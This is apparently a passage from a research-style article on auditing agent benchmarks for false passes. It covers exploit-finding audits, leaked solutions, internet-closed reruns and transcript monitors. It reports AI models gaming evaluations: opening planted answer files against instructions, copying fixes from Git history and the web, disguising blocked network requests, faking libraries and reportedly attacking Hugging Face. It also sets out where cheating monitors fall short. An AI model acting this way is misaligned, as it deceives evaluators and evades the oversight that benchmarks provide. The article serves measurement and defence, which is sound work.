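A pass by an attacking agent still doesn't prove that a shortcut exists, because the agent may have solved the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task in 1,027 of its 2,462 attacks, despite its instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. The hacks therefore have to be separated from the honest solutions. A language model did most of this sorting, and the researchers checked the first 49 environments with a reported hack by hand and found no false alarms. The choice of attacking model also matters for the audit,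 because a model that tends to solve tasks honestly is poorly suited to finding shortcuts in tasks it can do.

These attackers saw only what an ordinary test-taker sees. BenchJack, the audit system that Wang, Li and colleagues built at Berkeley, also reads the benchmark's code. It works in three stages:

1. It maps the scoring functions, the task files and every point at which the grader handles something the agent controls.
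2. It searches for the eight classes of weakness and records each flaw with its location and severity.
3. It writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came from flaws in shared components. One flaw in a grader that every task uses can therefore be more serious than many flaws that each affect one task.

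### Repairing and attacking again

After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed. But when Wang, Li and colleagues used it to audit the repaired benchmarks, it often found new ones. Only four repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their agents and graders shared an environment, which a small patch can't change.

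The researchers then repeated the cycle on four benchmarks with sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though a different attacker might have.

Repairs can also cause a grader to reject honest work. To prevent this, Zhong, Segal and colleagues use three agents. A hacker attacks the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the attack, and a solver then attempts the repaired task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes. This check has to include varied honest solutions, though. On KernelBench the researchers used only the reference solution, and nobody noticed at the time that the fixer had blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

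They also tested the repaired graders against a stronger model than the one in the loop. On KernelBench, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks it only fell from 39% to 17%, and attacks based on published exploits still worked 39% of the time, down from 50%. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a repair for one protects the others. Terminal-Bench tasks mostly have their own tests, which probably explains much of the difference.

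### Why an exploit doesn't prove that a score was inflated

BenchJack's results show what a determined attacker could score on these benchmarks, but not how much of any published score came from cheating. A model taking the test normally may not look for a shortcut, may not find one, or may find one and not use it.

Researchers can measure how often models take an easy shortcut by planting one in the test environment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the solution and tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A note in the folder describes its contents, and a monitor logs every access. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. When the prompt included a general request to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and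 25.0% for GLM-5.2 but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. Even when explicitly told not to read the folder, Gemini did so in 16.3% of runs.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) instead planted shortcuts in the data. Agents had to build prediction models for three synthetic datasets. In one, the same entities (such as users or devices) appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up an entity's past values instead of predicting new ones. That raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test set with new entities. Judges classified 57.1% of all runs as cheating, including 82.5% on the task with overlapping entities and 16.3% on one with random labels.

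An evaluator can use a figure of this kind to make a rough estimate of the effect of shortcuts. Let *h* be the share of tasks with a usable shortcut, and *t* the share of those tasks on which the model takes it in a normal run. False passes from shortcuts then affect at most *h* × *t* of all tasks, and *f* includes only the affected tasks that are beyond the model's ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 14 hackable tasks, so *h* is 15.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol took those shortcuts as often as it opened the planted files when given no warning, *h* × *t* would be 5.4%. At the rate it opened them when given the general warning, *h* × *t* would be 2.5%.

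Both inputs are uncertain. The 14 tasks are a minimum, and a folder of answers is much easier to find than most real weaknesses. Roth and colleagues also found that agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, where a shortcut is most likely to produce a pass the model could not have achieved otherwise. An evaluator also can't take *t* from another benchmark. Four of the models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, a set of deliberately impossible programming tasks, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of cheating.

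Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that, in actual leaderboard entries, the loophole models used most often was finding solutions on the internet. It also lists cheating by people who submitted agents, including one agent with encrypted solutions stored inside it.

### Why a clean scan doesn't prove that no exploit exists

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed within a certain number of attempts. One KernelBench task had a weakness that let an agent make its own program look faster by slowing down the reference program. Agents that could not see the grader's code never exploited it in 49 attempts, but agents that could read the code exploited it twice.

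Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as about 6% per attempt. At that rate, at least one of 20 further attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. Models get many such attempts in a benchmark with many tasks and repeated runs.

Giving the attacker the code helps, but an attacker that follows a list of known weaknesses is still likely to miss new kinds. Roth and colleagues cite recent reports of models exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in their own test environments. When a scan finds nothing, evaluators should therefore also report which model was the attacker, what it could see, how many attempts it had and whether it could break a version with a known flaw, which they can plant themselves. If the attacker misses that flaw, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

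### How much careful review left behind in Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had unusually thorough checks before release. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that people and language models verified the tasks, with human review averaging three hours per task, and that an adversarial agent tried to cheat on every task.

Later, an outside researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The model had come out after the benchmark, so the original reviewers could not have used it. Claude gave one task a 2 and fourteen tasks a 3. The researcher reviewed those 15 by hand, rejected the findings for two and lacked the expertise to judge three more. That leaves ten tasks, or 11% of the benchmark, with findings that one person confirmed.

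In the lowest-rated task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them. The environment already contained finished copies of the files, and the tests compared only the files' contents, so an agent could pass without merging anything. In another task, the reference solution broke an instruction that no test checked. One of the two false alarms was about a 90% pass mark that the instructions had stated.

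The audit consisted of reading, so it didn't establish that any model had used these weaknesses. The researcher considered the 74 tasks rated 4 or 5 generally fine but didn't count the problems Claude had missed there. *Terminal Wrench* provides stronger evidence, since each of its 14 tasks comes with runs that passed by cheating. The two audits may have found different tasks, despite their similar totals. BenchJack, which could exploit the shared environment, hacked nearly all 89 tasks.

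The maintainers' own corrections mostly fixed flaws that could lower scores, rather than shortcuts that could raise them. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Nine depended on outside software or websites that had changed since release, and eight had given at least one valid approach too little time or computing power. The remaining problems were mismatches between instructions and tests. One agent's score rose by 12.1%. Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, also lists better resistance to cheating among the reasons for the changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. A stable ranking is not evidence that the scores were right, because a flaw that helps or harms every agent equally leaves the order unchanged.

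Terminal-Bench's review of new tasks for version 3.0 also includes runs by agents that try to cheat. The first release of version 3.0 had 74 tasks. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions had become public.

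## Finding solutions that have leaked to the model

A model may have memorised a public solution in training, may find it in the test environment, or may look it up on the internet during the run. CAISI separates training contamination from the other two because a model can look up answers even to a benchmark released after it was. Lookups are also easier to detect. The transcript shows when the model opens a file or fetches a web page, but it often contains no evidence that the model recalled a solution from training.

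### Solutions memorised in training

Before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it tested whether models remembered the original fixes. It had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 knew the task's ID, description, tests and reference patch, and had 15 turns to vary its prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

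All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of a leak than others. Gemini received only the ID of a task about username validation in Django, a web framework. It returned details of the description and the patch, including the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 also received part of the description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It gave the exact condition in the patch, which covers a missing password as well, but a programmer could have guessed most of that fix from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, with the comment above them. But the fix deleted those lines, so any model taking the test can read them in the old code.

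The probe shows that a model saw the material in training, but not how many passes depended on that exposure. In a normal run, nobody spends 15 turns prompting the model to remember, so it may never recall the fix. Even if it does, it might have been able to write the fix unaided, in which case the pass adds nothing to *f*, the undeserved passes. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks. Even a full count would be only a rough guide, because a model that can't recite a patch may still remember something useful about it. Dependence is easier to see in the run where GPT-5.2 recalled release notes, because the hidden tests required a parameter that the prompt didn't specify.

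An auditor can't calculate the share of false passes from the share of exposed questions, because the effect of contamination on scores varies widely. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by as little as 0.9% after mild contamination of one model and by as much as 92.9% after intensive contamination of another. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks were contaminated. Among these benchmarks, models did much better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

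Another approach is to compare what the model wrote with the reference solution. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an auditor model that estimates the probability that each patch was memorised. The auditor looks for signs such as distinctive comments, or code that matches the reference exactly when other solutions were possible, and discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would have produced anyway. If the auditor flagged an attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic removed that task for all of them. At a strict setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

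Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, which seems right. But a lower bound requires a claim about one model's level, not just the difference between two models. Anthropic also observes that adding the flagged tasks back left Mythos Preview's pass rate roughly stable while the older models' rates fell, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder fixes. The auditor can also miss memorisation when a model reproduces the idea behind a fix in different code.

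Statistical detection also misses many leaked solutions. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. The best method in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), which covers code benchmarks, averaged 0.67 precision and 0.65 recall, so about a third of its flags were wrong and it missed about a third of the memorised items.

A simpler check for questions that are supposed to require research is to run the model without tools. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its search tools and 24.0% with no tools and no thinking. In some of the runs without tools, the model still reasoned its way to the answer at length, so Anthropic also looked at only the short transcripts, where 15.1% of answers were correct. Anthropic considers 15.1% the better upper bound on memorisation, though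 it isn't a strict one, because a model that is allowed to think may recall more.

### Solutions left in the environment

One Monday in 2026, staff at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that their Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen by about 20 points over the weekend during a training run. The new score of about 64% would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) trace the gain to the Git history in the test environment, which records every change to a project. The benchmark's creators had reset each project to its state before the fix, but the later changes were still in the history. The agent searched the history for words from the task, found the change that fixed the bug and displayed it in full.

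A user had reported this flaw in SWE-bench Pro the year before, and Poolside also found it in several related benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied solutions from the history.

Leaks through Git history are easy to trace because the agent has to run particular commands to find the solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists these commands, which include searching the change log, looking up version tags and inspecting Git's internal database. Running one of them doesn't prove that the agent copied the solution, however. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later changes to a project, but none in which it viewed the fix for its own task.

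Deleting the later history from the original benchmark is the obvious repair, but it doesn't fix copies that people have already made. The company behind the code editor Cursor was still using SWE-bench environments from before the official repair when it ran the audit described below. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes another repair, which moves the old history to a hidden folder and restores it for grading. An agent that searched the whole disk might still find it, and the Center cautions that its repairs may not be comprehensive.

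Installed software can also hint that a solution exists. In one of Cursor's runs, the task was a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the test machine's copy of jq, but that copy was recent enough to include the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

A scaffold can also leak answers to the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials on nine benchmarks. One scaffold, which put worked examples into the prompt for τ-bench's airline tasks, leaked data and invalidated the results. They discovered this from the logs, after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold. Their log analysis covered four of the nine benchmarks. It left out USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, although the agent for that benchmark retrieves material from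 a memory that could also leak past solutions.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case in a test of extracting values from technical datasheets. The program that wrote the prompts copied each question's whole specification into them, including the expected value, the source text and the grader's margin of error. A search for suspicious commands would have found nothing, because the agent only had to read its instructions to find the answer. The researchers discovered the leak late in development, while reviewing their code. They rewrote the program to pass on only fields from an approved list, and repeated all the runs.

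Leaks are harder to rule out when an agent draws on a collection of past solutions. Some agents for machine-learning competitions do this, and their collections may include winning entries for the very task they face. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) finds that developers typically don't report whether they removed those entries. Some removed them by competition name, but that misses entries from later editions of the same competition. Concern about agents using past solutions is one reason the leaderboard for MLE-bench, a benchmark built from such competitions, has paused new submissions.

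### Solutions found on the internet during the run

After Poolside cleaned up the history, its agents tried to download the original projects from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and the package registries that distribute finished software. In one run, an agent tried to download an older release of Astropy to read an earlier version of the function it was supposed to repair. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

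*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presents its benchmark as contamination-resistant, and OpenAI's memory probe partly supports this. The probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. But an agent with web access can still look up solutions it hasn't memorised.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's audit of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8, one for each task. An auditor model was given the task and the transcript, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. In 57% of runs, the agent had found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the version history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

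Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in this setting, and about 55 of those points came from tasks where it retrieved the solution. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks some other way. Two other cases show a similar pattern.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detection system flagged 11 BrowseComp passes in which a team of agents had reached the answer by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

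In all three cases, the model lost roughly a quarter to a third of the passes it had obtained from a leak. The number of false passes was therefore much larger than *f*. Other evaluators can't assume the same ratio, because one case rests on 11 answers and some of the remaining passes may have come from memory or another leak. Still, the cases show that subtracting every retrieved pass can put the corrected score far below the model's ability.

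Detection systems also miss cases. Anthropic's original system missed all 11 of those answers, three more in single-agent BrowseComp runs, and three on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that, in some BrowseComp runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Two attempts succeeded and 16 failed. A list of websites known to discuss the answers might not include every copy of the key.

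Some searches are hard to classify even with a complete transcript. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. The search results may reveal the benchmark's name or a question's ID, a page may contain the passage somebody used to write the question, or a page may give the answer. Only the third reduces the task to copying, but finding the source passage can remove most of the work. Adams and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent working on a graphics task found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem. The agent didn't copy it directly, and programmers ordinarily find and adapt earlier work. Whether such a pass is false depends on what the evaluator meant to test.

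### Private tasks, date cut-offs and altered variants

Private tasks keep solutions out of public training data and off the web. OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval, its test of professional work. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check private tasks for the flaws they have found in public ones. Solutions to private tasks can also leak inside the test environment. The start-up Superconductor built a benchmark from its own team's past code changes. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents still recovered the solutions through the version history and GitHub's command-line tool.

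A date cut-off restricts the test to material from after the model's training. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after the model's training data ended, and the model scored 97.6% without tools. It can't have memorised those solutions, but the contest has only six problems. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates the method by generating questions about facts that changed after a model's cut-off, alongside questions about older facts for comparison. Evaluators must redo the cut-off for each new model, and it doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the run.

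Altered variants can help test for memorisation when a benchmark is already public. CharXiv asks questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in its training data. Staff changed 100 items to give them different correct answers, for instance by asking for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little. The comparison relies on the new items being about as hard as the old ones, because easier variants would hide inflation. Anthropic couldn't readily write equivalent variants for MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with many images in the training data, and chose not to report a score.

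### Runs with the internet closed

The most direct test for lookups is to run the same model with and without access to places where it could find the solutions. Cursor did this on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. For the restricted runs, Cursor removed the version history and blocked all network access except to approved package registries.

| Model and effort setting | Standard score | Restricted score | Drop in points |
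|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard setting but by only 6 in the restricted setting, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to very high adds 2.5 points in the standard setting but only 0.2 in the restricted one. Someone who saw only the standard scores would have mistaken that gain for better elicitation. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Jain says Cursor therefore doesn't treat the model's standard score on that benchmark as reliable.

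These drops aren't pure inflation, because closing the internet also removes legitimate help. CAISI had left access open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. Poolside didn't want to discourage agents from reading the source code of other libraries that a project uses. One Terminal-Bench task requires a video from YouTube, so an agent without access can't even begin. With *θ*, the share of tasks within the model's ability, held fixed, the identity from the first section gives

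*p*(open) − *p*(closed) = [*f*(open) − *f*(closed)] + [*u*(closed) − *u*(open)]

The first bracket is the inflation that the closure removed. The second is the extra tasks that the model missed because it had lost something it was entitled to use. If a score falls by 14 points, all 14 could be inflation, or 9 could be inflation and 5 could be lost help.

An evaluator can separate the two by looking at individual tasks. If the model passed a task in the open run without retrieving the solution and then failed it in the closed run, the cause was lost help or chance. Repeated runs show how much is chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also reports on another team's repair of the benchmark. After that team blocked leaks, one model failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed 15 it had failed. Blocking leaks can't have helped the model on those 15, so some results evidently change from run to run. Evaluators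 can also reduce the loss of help by putting the required software and documentation into the environment beforehand.

Restricting access only partly may leave some leaks open. Cursor's restricted setting allowed package registries so that agents could install dependencies, but CAISI had caught o3 using a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the fixed code. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control and the drop in scores a proxy for the combined effect of the leaks.

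Blocking internet access can also lead agents to cheat in new ways. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allows a connection only to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model, and the system refused it. Other agents that couldn't download a library built a fake one outside their patch. Those runs passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a clean copy. In the most serious case Rogero describes, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their tests.

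A run without internet access still can't rule out memorisation, because the public fixes in SWE-bench Pro are older than the models that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested. In such a run, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks. At most those four can count towards *u*, so if the model passed five others only because it remembered the fixes, its score of 99.4% is too high.

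## Reading the transcripts of successful runs

Reviewing tasks, attacking environments and tracing leaks shows an evaluator which false passes are possible, but someone has to read the transcript to learn how a model got a particular pass. A score obtained by cheating can be identical to one obtained honestly, so only the record of the run can show which it was, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes in presenting a test for cheating detectors.

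The evaluator chooses which runs to review and gives the reviewer the intended solution and a rubric of permitted and forbidden ways to solve the task. A language model then screens the runs, people check the ones it flags, and the evaluator revises the rubric wherever it led to a wrong or doubtful verdict.

### CAISI's review procedure

CAISI had too many old logs to read by hand, so it built a system that sends each transcript to three language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer receives the run's original score, the intended solution and a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The rubric gives examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and includes an "other" category for anything new. For each kind of cheating it finds, the reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the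 relevant message numbers, and it can mark that the cheating led directly to the pass. CAISI averages the three confidences and counts an average of 5 or above as a detection. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Giving reviewers the intended solution made their reviews more reliable, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Many cybersecurity tasks ask the model to find a flag, a secret string that proves it got in. Task authors hide flags in many different ways, and reviewers without the solution often mistook a legitimate find for a shortcut. Reviewers also struggled to tell whether a run had passed, so CAISI gave them the score as well. Knowing the solution also allows a crude first screen that flags every success achieved another way. This screen also flags many legitimate solutions, but CAISI preferred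 to start with "overzealous" reviewers and reduce false alarms later, because a reviewer that flags too little at the start may miss a whole type of cheating.

CAISI used cases where the reviewers disagreed to find unclear rules, some of which were in the task prompts. The CVE-Bench prompt had told models to use only what they were given, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers would. The new prompt allows this, forbids looking up exploits and requires the model to use the specified flaw. Rewriting the prompts this way reduced false alarms.

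CAISI found that cheating produced a pass in 4.80% of runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, each type of cheating produced a pass in at most 0.3% of runs. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The percentages above are shares of all runs, so cheating accounts for a larger share of passes. If a model passed 40% of its runs, 4.80% of runs would be 12% of its passes.

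CAISI describes these rates as lower bounds. Human checking removed false alarms but could not add cases that the reviewer models missed.

How an evaluator combines the reviewers' judgments also affects what they miss. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two models look for runs in which the agent had access to the answer. When a flag from either model was enough, they caught 75% of the cases that people had confirmed and raised false alarms on 20% of the other runs. With a rounded-down average of the two scores, they caught only 39%, with false alarms on 4%. Because a missed case leaves the score too high, while a false alarm takes some reading time, an evaluator who wants to call a score a lower bound should send a run to a human reader whenever any reviewer flags it.

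### Why surprising successes are not enough

Evaluators have often read only the successful runs that looked suspicious. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* shows that this can miss cheating of this kind, commonly called reward hacking. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, METR first inspected unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, many of them failed attempts. On its HCAST software tasks, scores stop at 1 and many are pass or fail, so a run that succeeds by cheating looks the same as any other success. METR used a monitor for these tasks, a language model that reads runs and reports suspected cheating.

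METR also compared the two methods on one set of RE-Bench runs. Both found the same two cases. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest other warning signs, such as a success in very few steps or a model that solves hard tasks while failing easy ones. These are good reasons to read extra runs, but the evaluator still needs to read every success or a random sample of them. Runs chosen because they look odd don't show how common false passes are among the rest, and as models improve, a pass on a hard task stops looking odd.

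In a 2025 case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of cybersecurity runs, many of them more than 10,000 words long. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all. Reading only the successes would take much less time, because they were a minority of the runs and many were short. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. AISI began its manual reading with failures because it was looking for bugs and weak elicitation. It concluded that a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that puts a statistical limit on how common a problem is.

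The required sample size is easy to work out. Let *q* be the share of passes that are false, *s* the audit sensitivity (the share of false passes that the reader catches) and *n* the number of passes in a random sample. The chance that the reader finds nothing is

(1 − *qs*)^*n*

To rule out a *q* of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a reader who catches 80% of false passes needs about 75 clean transcripts, and one who catches 50% needs about 120. Mohl and colleagues recommend the first number for human readers and the second for automated scanners. The formula assumes that runs are independent, which they often aren't. In CAISI's CVE-Bench logs, several models had exploited the same few tasks, so reading ten runs of one task is less informative than reading one run of each of ten tasks.

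Some runs are too long for anyone to read in full. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task. Tools such as *Transect* (2026) condense a long transcript into a report with links to the original messages, but the reader then depends on the tool that produced the report. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a strong model could judge runs well from excerpts, but it did worse when a weaker model chose the excerpts.

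### Exposure, use and credit

A suspicious action in a transcript does not establish a false pass. HackDetect, an audit method from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, breaks the verdict into three questions:

1. Was there an exposure, meaning information or control that could raise the score without the intended ability?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Is the score misleading, because the grader gave credit for the result?

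A filter first picks out every event that might matter. A language model then judges each event against the rules of the task, citing the log, the submitted work and the grader's output. The model can read the saved files but can't run anything. A final check rejects any verdict whose citations don't exist or don't support all the steps.

Keeping these questions separate matters in practice. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, its pass is still legitimate. An agent that copies hidden labels and scores zero has cheated without inflating its score. On WildClawBench, a set of long real-world tasks, an empty submission got full credit, so the score was misleading even though the agent had exploited nothing.

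Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found problems in 431, or 18%. That average means little, because 331 of the 431 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents found the scientific paper behind a question and copied its solution. Another 24 came from the 36 runs on AutoLab. On every other benchmark the rate was 21.7% or lower, and five sets of runs had no cases. Five other sets contained only runs that somebody had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

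The Frontier Science audit covered every pass by two models, so it shows how much misleading passes contribute to a score. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 runs, or 59%. HackDetect classified 65% of those passes as misleading, and these account for 38 of the 59 percentage points.

When the researchers had a fair comparison, they also measured how much a shortcut added by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In five such cases, the difference was between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest difference was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they were not randomly selected.

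To check HackDetect's accuracy, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. It caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest ones. The other three had answered from memory. In this sample, 94% of its flags were correct, but that figure depends on how common cheating is. If only 5% of a benchmark's 1,000 passes were false, the same error rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 158 wrong ones. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on other benchmarks, since HackDetect flagged nothing in some large sets, but a person still has to check the flags.

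### Deciding what counts as a violation

One METR task asked agents to build a program that solves coding-contest problems. Agents often assumed that the answers were in the environment and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit looked like something the model had learned by cheating in training, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

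The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The attempt is evidence of how the model behaves, but it can't have produced a false pass, since there was nothing to find. In another METR task, by contrast, models were allowed to use only a small set of operations from a programming library. They often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the grader didn't reliably detect this. METR couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count. The motive doesn't matter for a lower-bound claim, because a model that broke the restriction hasn't shown that it can do the task within it.

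CAISI's *Background* takes this view of evaluations in general, defining cheating as a solution that violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the prompt forbade or what the model understood. Other audits count attempts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) treats any use of a known trick as a positive case, whether or not it raised the score, because the monitor there is meant to catch attempts. Both counts are useful, but the rate of attempts doesn't measure how inflated a score is. Mohl and colleagues separate the two with a scale on which 2 means a clear violation that doesn't appear to affect validity and 3 means one that changed passes or failures.

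Intent can also be vague. On a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the target program's secret key "is known to be" a certain word, then used it to forge a login cookie. It apparently remembered the key from training. Two scanners and a human grader rated this only a potential violation, since the key was public and a real attacker might know it too. Evaluators should decide what counts as a violation before reading the runs, because once they know the scores, it is tempting to choose the definition that gives the result they prefer.

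### How many known cases a monitor catches

METR built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to test its monitors. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models, but only 103 in which a model cheated without being told to. METR tested the monitors on the part that people had fully reviewed. The best monitor ranked a cheating run above a benign one 96% of the time. With its threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, it caught 87% of the cheating.

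Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 passes are false. A monitor with these rates would flag about 17 of them, along with 49 valid passes. A person could read those 66 runs instead of all 1,000, but about three false passes would remain in the score.

| Monitor | Known cases | Caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's best monitor | Reward hacking in MALT | 87% | 5% |
| HackDetect | Copied sources in Frontier Science | 76% | 17% |
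| Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Access to the answer | 70% | 16% |
| Mohl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Access to the answer | 42% | 5% |

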